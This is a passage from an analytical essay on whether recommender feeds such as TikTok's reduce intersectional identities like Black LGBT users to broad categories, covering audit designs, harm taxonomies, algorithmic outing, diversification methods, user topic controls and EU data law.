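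| White and LGBT | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Black, not LGBT | 80 | 44 | 55% |
| Black and LGBT | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| **All Black users** | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| **All white users** | 900 | 454 | 50.4% |
| **All LGBT users** | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| **All other users** | 880 | 444 | 50.5% |

A company that compared Black users with white users, and LGBT users with everyone else, would find accuracy gaps of less than half a percentage point. Accuracy for Black LGBT users is 20 points lower than for Black users or LGBT users overall, but better results for the other members of each group offset this in the averages.

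Calculating the fourth row separately shows a gap, but the gap could be due to chance. If the system's true accuracy for Black LGBT users were also 50%, it would get six or fewer of 20 predictions right about 6% of the time. A platform with a billion users could easily test more people if it knew who belonged to the group, but many users would rather not disclose their race or sexuality.

Accuracy also has a more basic weakness as a test of the third premise. The hidden part of a user's history contains only videos she had a chance to watch. Suppose TikTok never showed the Black student a Black gay video, and she finished white gay videos because they were the closest available. A system that predicted more white gay videos for her would score very well. The flattening would therefore count as a success, and the score would be highest for the users who had adapted to it most completely.

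### The missing experiment

Researchers have tested combinations of identities more directly in hiring. Escher and colleagues cite a study in which researchers submitted similar résumés to recruiting software under different names and found that the software strongly disfavoured names associated with Black men. Averages for all men or for all Black applicants could have understated this bias. The method would also suit a recommender built on a language model, because users can describe themselves in words. But a TikTok account has no name or field that reliably indicates the user's race or sexuality, so researchers have to signal identity mainly through what the account watches.

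It is hard for an audit to vary a combination of identities without also varying the individual identities. For example, an account that watches Black gay creators differs from one that watches only white gay creators in its overall exposure to Black creators, as well as in its exposure to the combination. A better design gives two accounts the same number of videos by Black creators and the same number by gay creators, and varies only whether the same videos count toward both totals.

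| Videos the account finishes | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| By Black gay creators, about gay life | 20 | 0 |
| By Black creators, on other subjects | 0 | 20 |
| By white gay creators, about gay life | 0 | 20 |
| By white creators, on other subjects | 20 | 0 |

Suppose researchers finish 40 videos on each of two accounts, and on each account 20 of the videos are by Black creators and 20 are about gay life. A system that only counts the separate signals would treat the two accounts alike. The researchers would then scroll through 200 videos on each account, watching every video for the same length of time to avoid signaling new preferences, and count how many are about gay life and by Black gay creators.

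If account A gets clearly more of these videos than the other account, the system has learned the combination. If both get many, the third premise fails in this case, even though the system may not distinguish between the accounts. If both get few, the system may not have learned the combination, or TikTok may have few such videos or be restricting them. Researchers could check the supply by using another account to search for such videos. They could also repeat the experiment with a pair of hobbies that overlap just as rarely, such as knitting and heavy metal. If TikTok recommends metal fans who knit but not Black gay creators, rarity alone cannot explain the difference.

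One pair of accounts would not be enough. Suppose the true share is 6% for account A and 3% for account B, or about 12 videos versus 6. That gap could easily arise by chance. With ten pairs, the expected totals would be 120 and 60, which would be convincing if the videos were independent draws, but an early recommendation can influence later ones in the same feed. Researchers should therefore compare whole accounts rather than individual videos, and would probably need more than ten pairs.

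Auditors would also need a reliable way to label the videos. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a language model to label each video's topic and stance from its author's name, description, hashtags, transcript and on-screen text. This is fast, but because it doesn't use the images, it would miss most Black creators who don't mention race, and guessing race or sexuality from appearance is unreliable. It would be safer to choose creators who describe their own identities in their profiles, and to have people label the remaining videos without knowing which account received which video.

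Audits commonly exclude accounts whose feeds don't reflect the trait they were trained to show, but doing so would distort a test of whether TikTok recognises Black gay viewers. An account whose feed never reflects that combination is a result, and excluding it would make the system look better than it is. In the audit of TikTok's comment sections, the researchers checked that each account's feed reflected its political leaning, retrained the accounts that failed and excluded those that failed again. This made sense because they wanted to study what left-leaning and right-leaning users see.

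Researchers could then test how much work it takes to correct the feed by making two copies of account A after the first 200 videos. One would keep watching every video for the same length of time, while the other would finish every Black gay video and skip the rest. If the second copy's feed improved within an hour, the student might have found Black gay TikTok by being patient. If it hardly changed after several days, her own efforts would probably not have been enough.

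## The harms to users

An audit could show that a feed contains no Black gay videos, but not whether their absence harms anyone. The fourth premise, that a feed showing only the broad version of an identity harms users, covers several kinds of harm. Reducing identities to broad categories may cause some of them and contribute little to others.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they describe into five types. Representational harms occur when a system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups, and allocative harms occur when it withholds money or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harms damage people's safety, privacy, well-being or control over their lives. Societal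 harms, such as the spread of false information, build up across societies. The main complaints about feeds fit three of these types.

| Complaint | What happens | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The feed leaves a group out, or shows a reduced or false version of it | Representational |
| Lost reach or income | Fewer people see a creator's videos, or she earns less from them | Allocative |
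| Distress or doubt | A user feels worse, or becomes unsure who she is | Interpersonal |
| A hostile audience | A creator's videos reach people who attack her | Interpersonal |
| Outing | Others learn a user's sexuality or gender identity without her consent | Interpersonal |

Users complain less often about extra work, which Shelby and colleagues count as a quality-of-service harm. Their example is people who change how they talk so that voice software understands them. The Black TikTok users who trained their feeds to show more Black creators did similar work. This work is a quality-of-service harm if white users get a feed they like without it, but the videos in which Black users described the work can't show whether white users do.

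To find out what LGBTQ+ people and journalists have objected to in practice, Myles, Duguay and Flores Echaiz, in *Mapping the Social Implications of Platform Algorithms for LGBTQ+ Communities*, analysed 343 English-language news articles from 2010 to early 2022. They identified five issues:

- Platforms predict users' sexuality or gender.
- Recommenders shape LGBTQ+ identities, relationships and culture.
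- Software meant to remove hate speech also removes LGBTQ+ people's posts.
- People struggle over how visible LGBTQ+ life should be online, and what that visibility does.
- Platforms' designs assume that users are straight and not transgender.

Of the articles, 112 were about filters, 106 about prediction and 81 about recommendation. These figures measure press attention, and a single scandal can produce dozens of articles. Even so, the press seems to have worried more about platforms hiding or identifying LGBTQ+ people than about platforms confusing them with one another. Myles and colleagues say they could not fully examine how sexuality and gender combine with race, disability or class, so complaints specific to Black or disabled LGBTQ+ people may be missing.

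### Misrepresentation

Flattening most closely resembles two kinds of representational harm in the taxonomy. One is erasure, where a group is systematically absent or under-represented. The other is treating social categories as natural and fixed, which can leave people "portrayed in overly reductive terms". The Black student's feed is a case of erasure if suitable videos existed and the system did not recommend them.

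The fourth premise risks being circular. If showing someone a reduced version of her identity is itself a harm, then flattening harms users by definition, and no evidence could count against the premise. The premise is informative only if flattening also makes people's lives worse in some other way, or if there is an independent reason to object to the picture of the group that flattening spreads.

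Some misrepresentation can be measured. *Gendering algorithms in social media* (Fosch Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) examined software that guesses users' gender. In a sample of 109 people, the software misgendered 8% of straight men, 16% of straight women and 25% of gay men. The higher rate for gay men is consistent with the software having learned the category "man" mostly from straight men, but the groups were small and the study found no clear correlation.

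A gay man may never learn that software has classified him as a woman, though he might notice odd advertisements. The error still takes away his chance to describe himself. Shelby and colleagues treat this as a harm in itself, but it is much milder than losing work or facing abuse.

### Reach and income

Creators often report losing reach, though their reports rarely establish the cause. They can also lose income. Shelby and colleagues cite research on software that reads a video's title and description to decide whether it can earn advertising money. This software penalises words with more than one meaning, which disproportionately harms queer, transgender and non-white creators. Myles and colleagues found many articles about a restricted mode that YouTube introduced in 2017 and about a lawsuit that a group of LGBTQ+ creators brought against YouTube in 2019. The restricted mode seemed to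 stop some LGBTQ+ creators from earning money.

These articles document creators' objections but don't measure their losses. The mechanism is probably a crude filter, such as one that restricts every video containing the word "lesbian". Such a filter loses detail in how the system labels posts, not in how it represents people.

A creator could also lose money when a recommender system groups her viewers too broadly. Suppose that 40% of Bolivians would finish a video joking about La Paz, compared with 10% of other Latinos. If the system tests the video on "Latino" viewers, of whom 2% are Bolivian, about 11% should finish it ($0.02\times0.4+0.98\times0.1=0.106$). The system may then stop recommending the video, even though it would have done very well with Bolivians. Nobody would have judged the creator or her subject unsuitable, and she would see only a low view count.

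### Distress and doubt

Users can also be distressed when a system identifies them correctly. Shelby and colleagues quote a woman who kept getting advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app what had happened. The system had apparently been right that she was pregnant. More detail about her tastes would not have helped, because the system had no information that her pregnancy had ended.

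The evidence that reducing people's identities to broad categories distresses them comes mainly from interviews. In some, LGBTQ+ users said they felt that TikTok treated their identities as less worthy of being seen. These users are the best authority on whether they felt hurt, but without a comparison group, the interviews can't show how they would have felt with a different feed.

Doubt about one's identity is harder to classify. The people Argyle interviewed had doubted that they were straight or cisgender, and were glad of it. The same process could go badly for a woman who is starting to think she is a lesbian, sees only one kind of lesbian in her feed and decides that she can't be one. Flattening would have misled her. But she might also give up the idea because a hostile video frightened her, and a survey question about "doubt" would record both cases the same way.

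### What surveys add

Surveys, which reach more people than interviews, suggest that benefit and harm often go together. More than half of the young LGBTQ+ Australians in the survey Byron analysed had found support for their mental health on social media. *Almost half of LGBTQ+ teens face online blackmail* (Wetherill, 2026) reports on a study in which 47% of LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 19 had been blackmailed online, often with a threat to out them. The same teenager could easily belong to both groups, since one service can introduce her to both kind and dangerous strangers.

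In Lutz and Aragon's smaller survey, 31 of the 59 respondents had seen violent content about Latinx people, and all but eight said that their feeds made them happy. At least 23 people were therefore in both groups.

These surveys offer little evidence about intersectional identities. Lutz and Aragon did not report happiness separately by race. The British survey by Ungless and colleagues separated people by disability, ethnicity and gender identity, but its questions were about censorship rather than well-being.

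None of them isolates the recommender's effect either. Blackmailers need only a way to contact their victims, and support on Instagram came mostly from close friends. Comparing heavy and light users of a feed could be misleading. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 LGBTQ+ teenagers are lonely offline. Half of the lonely teenagers are distressed, compared with 20% of the others, and the feed has no effect on distress. If 60% of the lonely teenagers and 30% of the others are heavy users, then 37% of heavy users are distressed, compared with 28% of light users. The feed would look harmful because lonely teenagers, who are more often distressed, use it more.

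A randomised experiment would avoid this. Researchers could randomly assign LGBTQ+ volunteers to one of two feeds with equal amounts of LGBTQ+ content, one of generally popular videos and the other matched to each person's combination of identities. A difference in well-being after a month would be direct evidence on the fourth premise. Comparing TikTok users with people who don't use it would not separate the effect of flattening from the app's other effects.

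### Hostile audiences

The best data on hostile audiences come from *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok*. The researchers searched for 41 hashtags common in anti-trans videos and 26 common in pro-trans ones, and collected data on 59,860 videos. They mapped which users responded to one another and used a language model to classify the users' videos as anti-trans, pro-trans or neutral. Anti-trans users outnumbered pro-trans users by about 5 to 1 in the network of tags and replies, and by 2.5 to 1 among users whose videos incorporated someone else's.

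The ratios are probably too high. In a test on 300 hand-labelled videos, only 37% of the videos the model labelled anti-trans were anti-trans. The test set contained 52 anti-trans and 160 pro-trans videos, but the published error rates imply that the model counted about 94 and 134. If it made similar errors in the network, a true ratio of roughly 2.3 to 1 would look like 5 to 1. The researchers also analysed only the largest connected group of users in each network. This may have excluded many pro-trans users, who tended to be isolated or to form small, close clusters. The sample was also collected through hostile hashtags, so it can't show what share of TikTok is hostile.

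The two sides interacted a great deal. The study measured this with assortativity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when people mostly respond to their own side. For replies it was −0.79, or −0.93 without neutral users. The researchers interpret this as anti-trans users attacking pro-trans users. But assortativity doesn't show which side responded to the other, and a trans woman's video refuting an insult also adds a link between the sides.

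Reducing identities to broad categories explains little of this hostility, because the attackers distinguish between groups of trans people. One popular hashtag abbreviates "You will never be a woman" and targets trans women. A search for the equivalent hashtag for trans men returned few videos, and people attacking trans men were more likely to use #savethetomboys.

If the recommender counts an angry comment as engagement like any other, it may show the video to more viewers who are likely to leave one. This could happen even if it classified the creator accurately, because the error is in how it interprets the reaction. The study can't test this because it measured replies, not recommendations, and an attacker might have found the video through a search or another anti-trans account.

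### Outing

A study in *Gender, Place & Culture*, led by Justin Ellis of the University of Newcastle in Australia, introduced the term "algorithmic outing". The university's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) explains that this happens when a platform infers a user's LGBTQ+ identity and reveals it through personalised content. The study's 20 LGBTQ+ participants, aged 18 to 60, found the experience sometimes validating and sometimes frightening, particularly when it happened in public.

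The definition of outing covers recommendations that may reveal something to the user herself and those that may reveal it to other people, though only the second is outing in the ordinary sense. A woman alone at home whose feed fills with lesbian videos may learn something about herself, but nobody else does. If the same videos appear while she is on a bus, the passenger beside her may learn it too.

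Participants mentioned cafés, workplaces and public transport as places where this could happen. They protected themselves with privacy settings, several accounts, or watching without posting. The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?* describes a 25-year-old lesbian who explored her identity from a profile without her name. Others feared that recommendations based on location would reveal them to people nearby. Some valued accurate recommendations for leading them to LGBTQ+ places in their area.

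The University of Newcastle's *LGBTQIA+ engagement with 'hybrid spaces' in the Hunter* (2023), a call for volunteers for what appears to be the same project, asked for people willing to discuss risks and benefits. People with strong feelings about either may have been more likely to respond. Neither account of the results gives the number of participants whom a feed had outed to someone else, or compares participants by race or disability. The interviews are good evidence that people fear outing and change their behaviour to avoid it, but they can't show how often outing happens.

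A bystander who infers a user's sexuality from their feed can also be wrong. Suppose that 10% of phone users are queer, and that 30% of the videos in their feeds are recognisably queer, compared with 2% in everyone else's. A passenger who watches three videos over someone's shoulder has a 66% chance of seeing at least one queer video if the user is queer, and a 6% chance if not. About 45% of the users whose screens show one are therefore not queer. Shelby and colleagues point out that people can discriminate because of a false inference about someone's sexuality as well as a true one.

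The platform's own staff may also learn what someone watches. Wells and Tau (2023) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *TikTok Tracked Users Who Watched Gay Content, Prompting Employee Complaints* that TikTok had logged categories of content and users to increase engagement. According to The Advocate's *TikTok Tracked When Users Watched Gay Content*, the company didn't ask users about their sexual orientation, but it catalogued videos under topics such as "LGBT". A dashboard showed employees the ID numbers of users who had watched these videos.

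For at least a year, TikTok staff had access to data on which users watched gay content, former employees said in Garfinkle's *TikTok Tracked People Who Viewed Gay Content, Categorizes Users In ‘Clusters’* (2023). Those who had worked at other technology companies considered such access unusual. In 2020 and 2021, staff in the United States, Britain and Australia warned that someone could use the data to blackmail people in countries that criminalise homosexuality. PinkNews' *TikTok kept list of users who watched LGBTQ+ content, former employees say* (2023) reports that, according to one former employee, workers in China had access. TikTok kept similar lists for other topics, but these worried the employees less, according to Metro Weekly's *TikTok Monitored Users Who Watched LGBT Content*.

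A TikTok spokeswoman told Wells and Tau that the company had restricted access, and TikTok also said that it had deleted the dashboard. The American government later alleged in a court filing that another internal tool let staff in the United States and China search for users' views on subjects such as abortion and religion (Fortune, 2024). The published reports on the LGBT list don't show that anyone used it against a user, but the information existed in a form that would have made this easy.

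The list also supports the first premise, because it shows that TikTok used at least one very broad identity label internally, though not that the feed ranked videos by it. The label put a bisexual woman, a trans man and a straight fan of drag in the same group. That grouping would be a poor basis for choosing their videos, but it could be enough to endanger them, because a hostile official doesn't need to know which kind of LGBT person someone is. A system therefore has to recognise something about a user to out them, but a very broad category is enough.

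People can't easily protect themselves by leaving these platforms. Nobbs and Narayan (2026), in *Between Visibility and Vulnerability*, describe online spaces as vital to people with diverse sexualities and gender identities, who use them to find information and one another. The danger is also growing in some places because LGBTQ+ people face renewed criminalisation in many jurisdictions (Ellis, 2025, *Digiqueer criminology and the new LGBTQ+ visibility*).

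### The contented user

Suppose a gay man's feed consists mostly of muscular men, pop divas and catty best friends. The feed stereotypes gay life, but he loves it. Whether this is a harm under Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy depends on which of their definitions is used. They define harms in general as "adverse lived experiences", and he has had none. But they define representational harm by its effect on the standing of social groups, so the feed could be harmful even though he enjoys it.

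It would be patronising to assume that a gay man is worse off because his feed shows him divas and gym content. Some gay men like these things, even though they are stereotypes. If he chose this feed knowing what else was available, overriding his choice would replace one narrow idea of gay life with somebody else's.

But he may not know what else is available. The feed arguably harms him if he would prefer a different one once he knew it. To test this, researchers could give contented users a more varied feed for a month and then let them choose between the two. Their choice might only reflect familiarity, so a second group should start with the varied feed and switch to the stereotyped one. If both groups mostly choose whichever feed they had last, their choices reflect habit. If both mostly choose the stereotyped feed, there is little reason to think it harms them.

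A feed that satisfies its user may still harm other people. The Star's *Are you a macho man or sexy woman?* (2026) covers two filmmakers who examined how feeds give men and women different messages about who they should be, and who warn of consequences outside the app. A man who is happy with a "macho" feed, for example, may be unpleasant to live with. This concern is plausible, but the harm depends on what he learns from the feed, and he could learn the same thing from a feed based on a very detailed model of his tastes.

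A more direct harm arises because recommenders predict what each user will like from the behavior of similar users. Suppose that 1,000 gay men have similar viewing histories. Of these men, 900 have a 50% chance of finishing a sketch about a catty best friend and a 20% chance of finishing a video about a gay farmer. For the other 100, the chances are 10% and 60%. Until the system can distinguish the two groups, it predicts that each man has a 46% chance of finishing the sketch and a 24% chance of finishing the farmer video, so it shows all of them the sketch. This suits the 900, but the other 100 get a stereotype because of what the 900 enjoy, and the creator of the farmer video loses viewers who would have liked it.

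## Would finer categories help?

The 100 men who would rather watch the gay farmer need a recommender that can tell them apart from the other 900. That gives the company a record that singles them out, which somebody could leak, sell or hand to a government. Other intersections carry the same risk, because a system usually has to detect who belongs to an intersection to serve it well.

Finer categories make it easier to identify a person. At a college with 2,000 students, of whom 10% are LGBT and 5% are Black, a list of LGBT students would have 200 names. If the two traits are unrelated, a list of Black LGBT students would have 10, and narrowing that list by home town might leave one.

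A recommender can expose users' sexuality even if its embeddings have no field for "lesbian". Someone with access to the embeddings and to the stated sexuality of a few hundred users could train a simple model to guess everyone else's. Embeddings that serve lesbians better would probably also make those guesses more accurate. The model would still make mistakes, because the embeddings are learned from what people watch rather than who they are. For example, it would classify a straight woman who loves videos about lesbian farmers as a lesbian.

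### Refusing categories or using them

Researchers who study inequality faced a similar choice long before recommenders. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, distinguishes three approaches by their attitude to categories:

- *Anticategorical* work rejects categories as simplifying fictions that help to produce inequality.
- *Intracategorical* work studies one neglected intersection closely, as the interviews with ten Black TikTok creators did.
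- *Intercategorical* work adopts existing categories provisionally in order to compare groups, as an audit does when it compares Black LGBT users with white LGBT users.

A recommender that learns unnamed clusters still sorts people into groups. Anticategorical researchers object to the sorting itself, because they think it leads to exclusion whatever the groups are called.

Finer categories may never be fine enough. McCall describes how researchers divided gay and straight into more and more groups, and expects that every group will eventually be challenged and split. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so an app with a million users would have fewer than 1,000 people per combination on average, and far fewer in the rare ones. Yet McCall points out that many feminists of colour criticised broad categories without rejecting categories altogether.

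The intercategorical approach leaves open whether finer categories are needed. McCall credits Irene Browne with treating complex differences between groups as a hypothesis, so a broad category may turn out to describe its subgroups well enough. Black and white gay viewers, for example, might want much the same cooking videos but different comedy about families. A platform could test this for each topic instead of using one list of identities for everything.

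### Glissant's right to opacity

The Martinican poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant, in *For Opacity*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Poetics of Relation*, objects to the demand that people be understood before they are accepted. He argues that in Western thought, understanding someone means measuring them against a scale, which reduces them. In his view, a right to difference removes the ranking, but people are still measured: "I admit you to existence, within my system." Facebook's 56 extra gender options fit this description, since users could select "agender" only after Facebook had added it to the list.

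Glissant therefore also claims a right to opacity, a right not to be reduced to something transparent. He thinks people can live and build together, and even feel solidarity, without fully grasping one another. Blas (2018) argues in *Informatic Opacity* that this idea has become urgent for technology, a subject Glissant seldom discussed.

Some queer users also worry about letting an algorithm define their identity. One of them, Jocelyn, told the Washington Blade (2024) that it felt wrong to be "handing over the keys of self-identification" to an algorithm nobody understands. Finer categories would not answer this objection and might strengthen it.

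Opacity does not justify the broad feed either, because Glissant refuses to have his identity fixed in an essence or mixed into an "amalgam". A platform that treats a Bolivian woman as generically Latina also reduces her, and less accurately than a finer category would. Davis (2019) argues in *The Politics of Édouard Glissant's Right to Opacity* that opacity is a political achievement, not something people have automatically. On an app that records every pause, users would presumably need rules or tools to achieve it.

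The Black student who wanted Black gay TikTok did want other people to recognise her. This is compatible with opacity if a community can see who she is without the company knowing, so it matters how much each remedy requires the company to know about its users.

### More detailed tags

The simplest remedy is to allow labels that are more specific, and several at once. A video that moves between Spanish and English could have both language labels, and one in Zapotec could have its own. The obvious problem is that a narrow label has little data behind it. A common solution in statistics is to start from the broad group's average and move towards the narrow group's as evidence arrives:

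$$\text{estimate}=\frac{n}{n+k}\,r_{\text{narrow}}+\frac{k}{n+k}\,r_{\text{broad}}$$

$r_{\text{narrow}}$ and $r_{\text{broad}}$ are the shares of viewers in each group who finish a video, $n$ is the number of viewers observed from the narrow group, and $k$ sets how much evidence is needed to outweigh the broad average. If 50% of Bolivians but 10% of Latino viewers overall finish a joke about La Paz, and $k$ is 100, the estimate for Bolivians is 17% after 20 Bolivian viewers and 43% after 500. If the two groups don't differ, the estimate stays near the broad average, so an unnecessary label does little damage to the ranking.

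The formula helps only if the system shows the video to enough Bolivians. There is hardly any evidence from real feeds, and nobody appears to have tested whether adding identity tags makes recommendations more specific for the people the tags describe. Creators can also make any new label less precise by listing many country names or using #wlw and #le interchangeably.

Public tags also create a safety risk, because a hashtag that helps trans women find one another also helps their attackers find them. Researchers mapping anti-trans users on TikTok used hashtags to locate pro-trans videos. A tag that only the platform can see avoids this risk, but the creator may not know about it or be able to correct it.

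DeVito and colleagues based their design exercises on value-sensitive design, which studies what users think a system ought to do as well as how they experience it. The researchers propose self-determination and inclusion as rules of thumb for changing existing platforms and building new ones. For tags, self-determination means preferring labels that people choose and can withdraw over labels inferred for them.

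It is less clear whether finer categories would help inclusion, because giving each subgroup its own space and rules could weaken alliances. DeVito and colleagues therefore prefer a shared LGBTQ+ identity with plenty of room for difference within it. On this view, a Black lesbian creator should be able to reach both lesbians in general and Black lesbians specifically. Two tags on one video would let her do both, but a separate space for Black lesbians might not.

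### Reserving places in the feed

Calibration and multiple vectors can protect a minor interest once the system has data on it. Diversification can add variety to the results even when a user's history shows no sign of varied interests.

The most relevant example is from Pinterest. *Representation Online Matters* (2023) describes how the company's engineers increased the range of skin tones in beauty and fashion results. The system first identifies requests for which skin tone is likely to matter. It then retrieves candidate images separately from several ranges of skin tone, so the later stages have varied images to choose from. Finally, a ranking step balances relevance against variety.

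For this last step, Pinterest moved from simple rules to a method called a determinantal point process, which scores a whole set of items together. For two items, the score is

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ measure how relevant the items are and $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar they are. Say that the first place in a feed goes to a comedy sketch by a white gay man, with a relevance of 1. A second sketch by a similar creator has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, which gives the pair a score of 0.29. A sketch by a Black gay man has a lower relevance, 0.7, but a similarity of only 0.3. That pair scores 0.45, so his sketch gets the second place.

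If the system measured similarity by topic alone, both candidates might have a similarity of 0.8. The Black creator's pair would then score only 0.18, and he would lose the place. Diversification therefore still depends on a choice of categories, because someone has to decide which differences count.

A recommender could put sensitive labels, such as race, on content instead of viewers. It could then show every viewer of gay TikTok a wider range of creators without inferring which viewers are Black. If Black creators make 5% of gay videos, a selection of 20 that ignores race would include one of their videos on average. Reserving a fifth of the places for them would raise that to four, and viewers' responses to those videos would give the recommender the data it lacked.

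Pinterest's engineers reported large gains in diversity with a neutral or positive effect on engagement. The result may not carry over to comedy or dating stories. Someone looking for lipstick has a practical reason to want to see it on skin like her own, while viewers of a sketch may skip unfamiliar creators more often. Skin tone is also a crude proxy for race, and no image reliably shows that someone is bisexual, so a platform would have to rely on what creators say about their own sexuality.

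Separate quotas can also leave out everyone who belongs to both groups. A feed of ten videos could meet a target of half for each group with five by straight Black creators and five by white gay creators. To guarantee places for Black gay creators, a platform would have to reserve them within a topic, such as for Black creators within gay TikTok, or for that combination specifically.

### Training the feed by hand

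User controls seem to avoid the dilemma by letting people decide what to reveal, though for years the main control was the user's own behaviour. In *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm*, Simpson, Hamann and Semaan (2022) used interviews, including the one with the Black student, to study how LGBTQ+ users "domesticate" TikTok, or make it a settled part of daily life.

Domestication theory divides this process into four stages, which the University of Colorado Boulder lists as appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. A television, for example, enters the home, gets a place in it, becomes part of the daily routine and eventually shows other people something about the household. The participants liked TikTok but felt they never completed the process, because they could not fully control the version of themselves that the app worked with. Simpson and colleagues describe a constant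 mismatch between TikTok and users' "moral economy", roughly their sense of what belongs in their lives.

Users can find it as hard to get rid of unwanted videos as to keep the ones they want. The 14 people whom Vera and Ghosh interviewed between December 2022 and February 2023 used at least eleven tactics between them, including unfollowing accounts, reporting videos and contacting support. One woman filtered out "marriage", "engaged", "bride" and several related words. Videos containing those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept coming. Blocking creators didn't remove a genre either, because other creators' videos still appeared. One participant deleted her account after failing to get rid of videos about perfect morning routines.

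Vera and Ghosh use the term "algorithmic persistence" for users' feeling that the system keeps recommending unwanted videos despite their serious efforts to stop it. They recruited participants by asking people what they were trying to avoid, so users who had solved the problem easily were less likely to take part. Only two of the 14 participants had used the "Not interested" button, which is effective but hard to find, so some of the persistence may come from users not knowing about it.

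The unwanted subjects included Pakistani culture, which shows that someone may not want a particular identity in her feed at all. But blocking can't add missing videos, so one participant who wanted to see more videos about racial justice followed Black creators who made them.

### The new topic controls

Platforms have since added more direct controls. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) introduces "Manage Topics", a set of sliders for "over 10 popular topics". RouteNote, a music distributor, says they include dance, travel, nature, humour, sports, and fashion and beauty. None concerns identity, and moving a slider to the bottom doesn't remove a topic completely. Social Media Today noted that such broad topics contain a lot of nuance. They are coarser than the hashtags the Black student already had.

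TikTok also added filters that use AI to block synonyms of a chosen word, which might have helped the woman with the wedding videos. But these filters could create a new kind of flattening. A lesbian who blocks a slur could lose videos by other lesbians who use the word proudly, unless the filter can distinguish that use from an insult. TikTok planned to let users deselect individual synonyms.

Instagram's control is potentially much more specific, because users can type their own topics. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, updated June 2026), users can view an AI-written summary of the interests Instagram has inferred and ask for more or less of any topic. The feature began with short videos, now also covers the main feed and the Explore page, and is available worldwide in English.

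Facebook has a similar tool. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that an interest the user adds by hand gets extra weight for a limited period. That may suit hobbies with plenty of videos. If Facebook has few videos about a small group, the period might end before the user has seen enough of them to show that she likes them.

YouTube lets some users in the United States describe the feed they want in a sentence, in English. Its example is guided meditations under ten minutes, but the help page doesn't exclude a request for Black lesbian comedy. YouTube first allowed one custom feed per person, and Social Media Today reports that it later raised the limit to eight. Prompts expire after a few weeks without use.

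These typed requests come closer than anything so far to what the student needed, but how well they work for identities is unknown. A system could accept "Black gay comedy" and then search only for the nearest topic it has stored, "LGBTQ humour". It could also reject the request, as TikTok did when Arseneault asked for queer videos. Researchers could check the new tools by entering "gay comedy" on one account and "Black gay comedy" on an identical one, then comparing the results, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

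The tools also create new records, and a typed request is more explicit than a viewing habit. Instagram puts a label such as "From Running" on posts it recommends because of a chosen interest, and it invites users to share their interests with friends. If a label named a sexuality, a passenger who saw the screen on a bus would know why the video was recommended. YouTube's custom feed works only for people with watch history turned on, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*, and what they watch there may influence their ordinary recommendations.

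### A feed without profiling

People in the European Union who don't want a platform to infer their interests have another option. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The rule covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

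TikTok announced in August 2023 that Europeans who turned personalisation off would see popular videos from their own area and around the world in the For You feed. Turning it off protects them from inferences but is likely to make flattening worse, because the majority decides what is popular. If one popular video in 1,000 is about Black gay life, someone who watches 200 videos a day will see one every five days on average.

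A feed of followed accounts works much better for people who know whom to follow. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes an option to see non-personalised content from people the user follows. If the student followed 40 Black gay creators who each posted three times a week, she would get about 17 of their videos a day. The system wouldn't need to infer anything about her, though her list of follows would still reveal something about her. This kind of feed would do little for people who discovered they were queer through videos they hadn't known to look for.

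The option also has to be usable. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had returned users to the profiled feed after they chose the non-profiled one. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to preserve users' choice. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the Act. That case concerns compulsive use, so a remedy could reduce personalisation without improving the feed for minorities.

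### When a guess counts as sensitive data

European law also limits what a platform may infer. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals, among other things, racial or ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The most important exceptions here are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The article does not list gender identity separately.

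The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the prohibition broadly, so that it also covers data from which a sensitive fact can be inferred. In an August 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online, it held that a partner's name is protected because it can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.

In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court applied similar reasoning to visits to websites and apps. Collecting data on those visits falls under Article 9 if the data can reveal sensitive information, even if that information is wrong or the company didn't want it. Visiting a site doesn't make the information public. By the same reasoning, an unnamed cluster of viewers who watch lesbian videos could be sensitive data, even if it includes straight women and no engineer has looked at it.

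The court limited the exception for public data in October 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public discussion. The court held that this remark did not entitle Meta to personalise advertising using other data about his sexuality obtained outside the platform. A creator who describes herself as bisexual in her profile has therefore not agreed to every inference a company might make from her behaviour.

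A broad category is enough to bring data under Article 9 of the GDPR. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing user data with advertisers without valid consent. The regulator reasoned that being on Grindr strongly suggests someone belongs to a sexual minority, even if it doesn't indicate which one. Keeping only the label "LGBT" would therefore not exempt a platform from Article 9, and it would give users a worse feed.

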